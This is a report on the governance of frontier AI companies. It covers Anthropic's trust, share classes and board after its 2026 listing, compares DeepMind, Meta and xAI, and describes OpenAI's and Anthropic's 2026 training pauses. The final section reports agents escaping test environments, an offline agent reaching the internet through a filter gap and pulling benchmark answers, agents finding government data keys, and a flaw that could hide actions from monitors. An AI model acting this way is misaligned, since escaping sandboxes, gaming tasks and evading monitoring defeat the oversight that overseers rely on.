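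Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than managing property for particular people as an ordinary trust does. Its aim is the same as the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those it affects and its public benefit, so they aren't required to put safety above everything else. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but members of the public can't sue the trustees for neglecting their duty.

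Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic expected them to stay out of everyday decisions and ordinary commercial strategy and to focus on extreme risks. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully instead of racing to be first.

The trust must also receive notice of certain major actions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. Notice gives the trust time to act through its directors but doesn't let it veto these actions.

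### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance but needs stronger checks as its effects on society grow. It promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that the trust had the right to one of five board seats in late 2023. It filled that seat in 2024 with Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The trust gained its majority well before the deadline, which Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, puts in September 2027.

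Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. By 7 October the trust had not replaced him. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, and loops urged the trust to fill the seat.

The trust thus reached its board majority early but lacked it for more than four months while Anthropic prepared its listing. During that period, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders were about to get extra voting power for the first time. Nobody outside the company knows whether a fourth trust-appointed director would have opposed the plan.

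### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The prospectus sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together, 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
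| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, with one restriction; no general vote | None |

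General votes cover most shareholder decisions, including the election of directors outside Class T. The Class F share keeps 50.1% of these votes however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder who remains with Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

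The seven founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares were worth about $141 billion at the listing price, roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The founders would keep control after giving that equity away because Class F votes don't depend on how many other shares they own.

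The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, but their Class N shares carry no general votes. Anthropic also put Class N shares equal to about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

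Class F disappears once fewer than three founders remain, after a delay of 90 days according to Lichtenberg, or about three years according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The Standard (2026) reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would become the strongest force on the board.

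### Three board seats or four?

Accounts of the listing disagree about how many directors the trust controls. The Tech Portal gives it four of the seven, as does Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-compiled digest of a news story, gives a more complicated account. The trust alone elects three directors, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control the committee.

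The more complicated version is probably right. The digest isn't an ideal source, and it gives the founders 51% of the votes instead of 50.1%. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, also found one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. On the prospectus's cover, Anthropic says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors. Reports of four trust seats correctly count the directors in that class, but the trust can fill only three of those seats without the committee's consent.

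Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. The trust's formal majority therefore lets a founder sit on the committee that can block the trust's fourth choice.

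The trust may have lost some power in the listing. In early October, loops listed four seats that the trust could fill and mentioned no committee with a say over any of them. But the trust had signed a voting agreement that Anthropic hadn't published, and that agreement may already have limited the trust's choices.

### Who can overrule the trust

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust and its powers by agreement with either the board or the other shareholders. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic didn't say how large it was.

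If that majority were two-thirds of the shares, a few large investors might be able to abolish the trust together, but if it were 95%, almost any large investor could block them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

The charter in force before the listing didn't resolve this objection. According to loops, the charter let shareholders convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to override the trustees must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which wasn't public either.

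Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, since the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote on such special matters through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. Coverage of the filing has generally not reported what majority an override requires. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because several groups have to agree.

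This arrangement gives insiders a large part in deciding whether the trust keeps its power. Fried and Reiter would give that role to a large majority of investors. Anthropic's founders and employees are investors too, but a cautious trust would restrict their work. However, employees who have pledged most of their shares to charity have less to gain personally from a rising share price, and some of them probably joined because of the mission.

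Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone with no duty to the mission. The directors would then answer to that holder, but they would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

### Replacing the chief executive

If the trustees lost trust in Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's directors did in theirs in 2023, they could not dismiss him themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after gaining all its board seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus either.

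The board would decide whether to dismiss Dario Amodei. He and Daniela Amodei hold two of its seven seats, and the founders' votes decide who holds a third seat. If those three directors opposed the dismissal, all four Class T directors would have to support it. The trust could replace any of its own three who refused, but it would need the nominating committee's consent to replace the fourth. If the fourth Class T seat were empty and Dario Amodei voted, the result could be a three-to-three tie, and he would keep his job.

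The trustees also can't tell their directors how to vote, because directors' fiduciary duties require them to judge for themselves whether a dismissal would be right. The trust could look for candidates who already shared its concerns, but that would take time, and the chief executive would probably notice.

If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, he could stay on the board with the support of four founders, and if enough employees agreed, the founders could try to overrule the trust. He might lose his own vote in Founder LLC if he left the company, because only continuing founders have one. Employees could also threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic, although the company wanted stability.

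The founders can't replace the chief executive on their own either. Four of them could vote Amodei off the board, but dismissing him as chief executive would normally take the votes of four directors. The founders elect only three, so they would need the support of at least one Class T director.

### Holding back a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic faced the choice in the earlier example, where releasing a flawed model three months early was worth $1.5 billion. If its managers wanted to wait, the structure would protect them well, because public shareholders couldn't vote the directors out and a buyer couldn't take over the company without the founders' votes.

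Anthropic could also afford the delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion more from the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Its purchases and leases due within a year totaled $69.8 billion.

The structure offers much less protection if the managers want to release the model. The trust cannot stop them. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board. The directors could still take up the question under their general authority, but if the founders' three directors sided with management, all four Class T directors would have to vote for a delay.

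The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. According to loops, the trust appointed Narasimhan and apparently Liddell. They are well placed to question managers about a model and bring a dangerous one to the full board. But two directors can't outvote the other five, so the committee could halt a release by itself only if the board had given it that power.

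The trustees have other ways to intervene, but these are slow. They can demand an outside review of a risk report under the Responsible Scaling Policy and, if the directors ignore the findings, replace those whose seats the trust controls. Anthropic could release a model well before this process is finished. The power to appoint directors is therefore better suited to changing how Anthropic makes decisions than to stopping a particular release.

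OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, a major advantage over Anthropic's trust. OpenAI's Foundation can also choose every director of the business without sharing that power with founders. Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the Foundation's directors, because the Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI's business and shares most of its directors with the business.

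### What the prospectus tells investors about profit

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may make decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic is unusually frank in including long-term interests, because it is telling investors that its caution might never benefit them financially.

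Anthropic also warns that pursuing its public benefit could mean delaying or abandoning business opportunities. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reports that the board might not resolve a conflict between shareholders and the public in the shareholders' favour. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the prospectus adds that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

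These warnings would help Anthropic defend a costly delay, because shareholders bought in knowing that one was possible. But they don't oblige the company to delay anything, and an investor couldn't successfully sue just because Anthropic had warned that it might give up profit and then never did. Anthropic also warns, in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

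Other parts of the prospectus give reasons to move quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI. He thinks the company plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, partly because it wants to sound like a normal business. Amodei, the chief executive, was more forceful on the day of the listing, when he promised to take as long as safety requires and wrote that "[w]e will not bend to either business or political pressure." The company's charter does not require him to keep that promise.

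### How much pressure the design removes

The strongest argument for the design is that outside shareholders can't punish the company for being careful, either by voting out its directors or by selling control to a less careful buyer. The law may also let the directors of a public benefit corporation accept the careful buyer's lower offer in the earlier example. CNA reports that a Delaware judge ruled earlier in 2026 that such a company doesn't have to get the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale.

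Founder control isn't necessarily bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites research by finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures can't show that unequal voting rights caused the difference, since successful founders may be better able to demand those rights. The figures also don't measure safety.

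Anthropic faces some commercial pressure that doesn't depend on shareholder votes. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals more than 13 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when it took in $16.96 billion and made an operating loss. Much of the spending is years away, but Anthropic can pay for it only if it keeps growing or raises more money, so even directors whom investors can't remove have reason to worry about a long delay.

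Amazon and Google also supply some of Anthropic's computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic plans to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google. The two companies have no vote on whether Anthropic delays a model, just as Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but Anthropic would be hard to run without their computers.

### Are the founders a safeguard or the main risk?

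In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This has some basis, since they left OpenAI together in 2020, have focused on safety and have promised to give away most of their shares. Seven people also hold the votes, so one founder who became reckless couldn't use them alone. SpaceX, by contrast, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public.

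But the trust matters most if the founders change their minds about safety, which is also when their power is greatest. They could refuse the trust's choice for the seventh seat, re-elect their own three directors and seek employees' support for overruling the trustees. The Los Angeles Times column notes that it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

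The timing makes this problem worse. In 2023 Anthropic planned to strengthen the trust as its technology became more dangerous. In 2026, when its models were far more powerful, it gave the founders new votes that will last until most of them have left. Mowshowitz expects that, on Anthropic's own forecasts, AI will have transformed the world well before then. If so, the trust would gain its full strength too late to influence the most dangerous decisions.

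The founders could argue that they took most of these votes from outside investors, not from the trust. Investors previously elected one director through their preferred stock, and removing that power protects the mission from commercial pressure. But that doesn't justify also giving the founders a say over one of the trust's four seats.

### Trustees and secrecy

In October 2026 the trust had four members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

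Shah was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Another original trustee, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined its trust in January 2026, but he was not among the four trustees in October. Half of the trustees had served for less than six months when the company listed.

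Trustees don't have to evaluate models themselves, so experience choosing leaders and dealing with governments may be more useful than a background in technical research. Stubbs can also follow a scientific argument better than most company directors. But at least one trustee ought to know enough about AI safety to recognise when a director accepts a weak explanation. Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He notes that the founders helped select the original trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trust less independent.

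Outsiders also have trouble judging what the trustees can do. In early October, neither the trust agreement nor the voting agreement was public, though loops thought Anthropic might release them as part of the listing. If the agreements restrict whom the trust can appoint, the trust has less power than its number of board seats suggests. Anthropic could have published the agreements without revealing anything about its models.

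There is no public record of the trustees openly opposing Anthropic's managers. This could mean that the trust is weak, but a power to replace directors can also have an effect without open conflict, because managers may drop a plan they expect the board to reject. In April 2026 the company gave the trust new powers over outside reviews, which it had little reason to do if it regarded the trustees as merely symbolic. The public record would look the same whether the trustees agreed with every decision, persuaded managers in private or never asked difficult questions.

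## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under conventional control

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave someone other than ordinary investors the job of protecting the company's mission. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build competing models under more conventional ownership, so comparing them with the first two gives a rough test of whether special structures make a company more careful. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a special governance structure, and Elon Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation before giving up that status.

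### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. According to 9to5Google, which drew on reporting by the magazine 1843, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. The board's membership was secret, though all three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on it.

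The agreement had two weaknesses. The ethics board's control began only with AGI. Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, so Google could have argued that a powerful model didn't qualify. Google also owned DeepMind, and an owner normally chooses the directors, who would have had to enforce the agreement against Google.

DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years to get more independence. They suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, and in spring 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. By then Google had been covering DeepMind's large losses for years and wanted to make money from its research. The founders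 probably had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still have turned Google down. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, wrote an early version of their trust into a funding contract in the company's first year.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman and gave up daily operations. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai could therefore release a model that Kavukcuoglu wanted to hold back, unless the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, intervened. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have enough votes to replace that board.

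Several engineers feared that losing Hassabis would break down the firewall between DeepMind and Google, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. But freedom to choose what to study doesn't give researchers a say over when Google releases a model or who may use it.

Alex Turner, who has resigned from Google DeepMind, says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. The safeguards from 2014 did not prevent the military deal, but the full terms of the sale aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a contract or only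 disappointed the sellers.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions against its purely financial interests. An ordinary corporation's board has wide freedom to do that if it can give a business reason, so Dean may have left more because of Google's priorities than because of its legal duties. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, which could give Google the kind of influence over the company that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

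### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company through shares that carry extra votes. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. Under that formula, Zuckerberg's 13.6% stake, the figure in McRitchie's lawsuit over diversified shareholders, would give him about 61% of the votes. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, Whitehead credits Alphabet and Meta with pioneering this model of founder control.

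Outside shareholders can't vote Zuckerberg out, but they can sue him. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their permission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 agreement to get users' consent before sharing their data. Shareholders then brought a derivative suit against Zuckerberg and other directors. They alleged that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations, and that it had agreed to the $5 billion settlement partly to spare Zuckerberg personal liability.

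The trial began on 16 July 2025 and was the first of an oversight claim under the Caremark test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The directors settled for $190 million after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to take the stand, and the court approved the deal in April 2026. The shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), so the settlement was less than 3% of their original demand.

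The directors' insurers paid the $190 million settlement to Meta rather than to individual investors, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). Zuckerberg, though a defendant, therefore gained slightly from the payment as Meta's largest individual shareholder. The settlement also required better privacy oversight and stronger whistleblower protection, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*.

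State governments got much more from Meta over child safety. A coalition of state attorneys general made an accusation similar to McRitchie's, but under consumer protection law. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hidden the risks, and illegally collected data about children under 13. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to settle on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial.

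NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts the cost of the settlement at up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta's own figure is about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps (de Andres and Alacaci, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*, 2026). Unless a parent lifts the restrictions, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them at night. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and can talk directly to the attorneys general. The deal still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it.

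The settlement also handles competition unusually well. Meta has to adopt the basic restrictions whatever its competitors do, and some tighten if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. For example, the daily limit would fall to one hour. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies instead let the company relax some commitments if a competitor is less careful. An AI developer could copy Meta's terms by promising to test for one month whatever its competitors do, and for three months if they agree to do the same.

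In 2026 Meta also delayed an AI model over safety concerns. The company has no trust or nonprofit that could have ordered the delay, but Zuckerberg had the power to delay the model himself. He could also have released it on schedule, and outside shareholders could not have outvoted him.

### xAI's change of form

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required an outsider to assess every year whether xAI was keeping that commitment, and required the company to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. These rules were stricter than Delaware's, which require neither an outside assessment nor a public report.

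xAI repealed its benefit status in May 2024 without announcing the change. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that the public learned of it over a year later from state filings. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public purpose. A benefit corporation's owners can generally vote to drop the status, so it binds the company only for as long as they want it to. Unlike OpenAI's business, xAI had no guardian whose consent it needed.

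Musk later merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company. He had moved SpaceX to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his Tesla pay package because Tesla's board was not independent enough. That ruling was later overturned. Musk and other insiders hold SpaceX shares that carry ten votes each, which gives Musk a clear majority of the votes. Whitehead adds that SpaceX planned to use stock exchange exemptions for controlled companies, so it would not need an independent board or pay committee.

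Whitehead also points to a new Nasdaq rule that lets very large companies join the exchange's main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index then have to buy the shares almost immediately. Because these funds have to hold the shares, they can't press SpaceX to improve its governance by threatening to sell, so outside investors lose some of the little influence they have left.

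The merger may also make it harder for shareholders to sue over unsafe AI. If xAI were independent, they could easily argue that model safety was central to its business. That argument is weaker for SpaceX, as it is for Alphabet, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Texas courts also don't have to follow Delaware's decisions on oversight.

Fan and Nguyen, who compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. At a company like SpaceX, Musk's votes would decide which directors could sit on it. The committee could still make sure that warnings reached the board, which was the main thing missing at Blue Bell, but its members would be unlikely to block a release that Musk wanted.

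### One person's judgement

Founder control removes much of the pressure that shareholders can put on a company to favour profit. Suppose Zuckerberg faced the earlier choice between releasing a flawed model now and waiting three months at an expected cost to the company of $1.5 billion. As a 13.6% owner, he would bear about $204 million of that. Angry investors couldn't remove him or sell the company to someone less patient if he waited, but investors who feared a disaster also couldn't stop him from releasing the model.

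Whitehead acknowledges that there is a reasonable case for founder control. Most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had formally met the criteria for good governance, so independent directors don't guarantee prudence. A founder can also think further ahead than a manager who worries about the next quarter. But a founder whose wealth is mostly in one company has a strong interest in its profits, and no employee or director can easily overrule him. Anthropic reduces this danger by dividing its founders' votes among seven people.

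Competition also puts pressure on AI companies, and extra votes do not relieve it. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, asks whether AI companies have solved the wrong problem by weakening their shareholders. The survey draws on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to mean a company's gradual loss of its social mission under market pressure and weak legal limits. Even if shareholders have no power, customers can still leave for a better model and researchers for a better-paid job.

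Voting control also doesn't change directors' fiduciary duties. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders lost part of a court case because they had openly put public service ahead of shareholders' wealth. A founder who controls an ordinary corporation and delays an AI model for the public's sake should therefore give a business reason as well.

### Does legal form predict conduct?

The five companies differ in who could overrule a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model.

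| Company | Legal form | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's board, which its founders can replace |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's board, which Musk can replace |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit control | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |
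| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | A majority of the board, part of which the trust elects |

In a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, law professor Maroussia Lévesque examines whether such differences affect what companies do. Lévesque compares the business structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct, and follows OpenAI through its time as a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation. All three companies say that AI is too important to leave to purely commercial incentives, but Lévesque concludes that they put their finances first whenever these conflict with their mission.

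Lévesque's main explanation is the cost of AI. Companies have to keep raising money to train and run their models, and investors want a return. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This explanation fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Alphabet, which can pay for much of its AI work from advertising revenue. If Alphabet behaves the same way, competition and its shareholders' interests are more likely reasons than a shortage of capital.

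*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announces the report, makes the more cautious claim that structure alone doesn't force companies to live up to their missions. The evidence for this is strong. OpenAI's nonprofit lost its fight with Altman even though it had full legal control, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause while its trust was in place.

The claim that companies always put profit ahead of safety is harder to defend. Anthropic delayed training its next model and, as Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports, pushed back its release schedule in late 2026. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked for a delay. These companies gave up some revenue or some of their lead, at least for a while. But Meta also delayed a model, so a delay alone is weak evidence that a special structure had an effect.

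Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken companies' incentives to put their missions first, but also to create new opportunities for shareholder activism. At Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, founders can outvote activists on most matters, so activists would have to rely mainly on lawsuits and listed companies' disclosure requirements, which apply regardless of who holds the votes.

Safety scores don't closely match legal form. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, companies under conventional control ranged from Google DeepMind's C, the same grade as OpenAI's, to xAI's F. That gap is much wider than the one between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which got the best grade. The index is an imperfect test of whether legal form affects safety, because the institute behind it has counted a company's structure as evidence of safety, under an indicator called *Company Structure and Mandate*. A company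 could therefore get some credit for its legal form alone.

Military contracts offer some evidence that corporate structure matters. Anthropic got into a standoff with the Pentagon, whereas Google, by Turner's account, accepted very broad terms. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that observers too often treat such disputes purely as a clash of values. It likens OpenAI's nonprofit to the foundations that control Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg, which pursue charitable goals while the companies compete like any others.

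But Anthropic's founders chose both its structure and its position on military work, so their values may explain both. Research on Responsible Care had the same problem, because chemical companies chose whether to join. The AI companies' customers also differ. Meta sells mostly advertising, while Anthropic sells its models directly, often to businesses that may care more about a supplier's reputation for safety. With so few companies, nobody can separate these influences statistically. Weiss declined to judge special structures by OpenAI's and Anthropic's record because a sample of two would be too small even if all the relevant information were public.

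Comparing one company's conduct before and after a change of corporate form would avoid some of these problems, because its founders and customers would stay much the same. But xAI gave up its benefit corporation status so early that there is little conduct from before the change to compare. OpenAI has a longer record, but its models became far more powerful and valuable during the same years, which could have changed its behaviour under any structure.

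Legal form may matter most when a careful leader leaves. Hassabis spent years seeking legal safeguards for DeepMind's technology, but Google refused to create a separate structure, and his successor took over in 2026 without one. If Altman left OpenAI, the next chief executive would still face a committee that could block a dangerous model.

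## The pauses of 2026 and the move to binding rules

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most valuable work several times because they thought it unsafe to continue. These pauses are the strongest evidence that for-profit AI developers can restrain themselves, since no government is known to have ordered any of the pauses. But most lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

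### What the companies stopped

Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | Some research, under new controls |
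| Summer, OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and early test results for the Astra model | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 7 August, OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, and Astra's release | Release began on 3 September | Tests suggesting Critical cyber capabilities | Astra work that met the rules |
| August, Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Models reaching real systems during tests | Essential training |
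| 25 September, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until 1 October | An agent reaching the internet | ChatGPT and services for developers |
| 28 September (reported), OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped | Internal safety tests | Work on the underlying model |
| November, Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | No particular incident | Sales of existing models and the share listing |

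OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also built automated monitors that need about 20% as much computing power as the work they watch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September, after the largest run had restarted.

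Anthropic at first suggested that it didn't need to pause as OpenAI had. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, the company disclosed its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 test runs had found three cases in which models escaped their test environments.

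OpenAI's September pause came after an agent that was supposed to work offline reached the internet. The agent's task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions and searched them for an answer. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filter. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

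The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August the company had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule covered only the most serious alerts, and it is unclear whether this alert was one of them.

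*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the September pause to other incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier. In one, agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education but collected only public information. Both problems may have influenced the decision.

Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws this revealed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but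 the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

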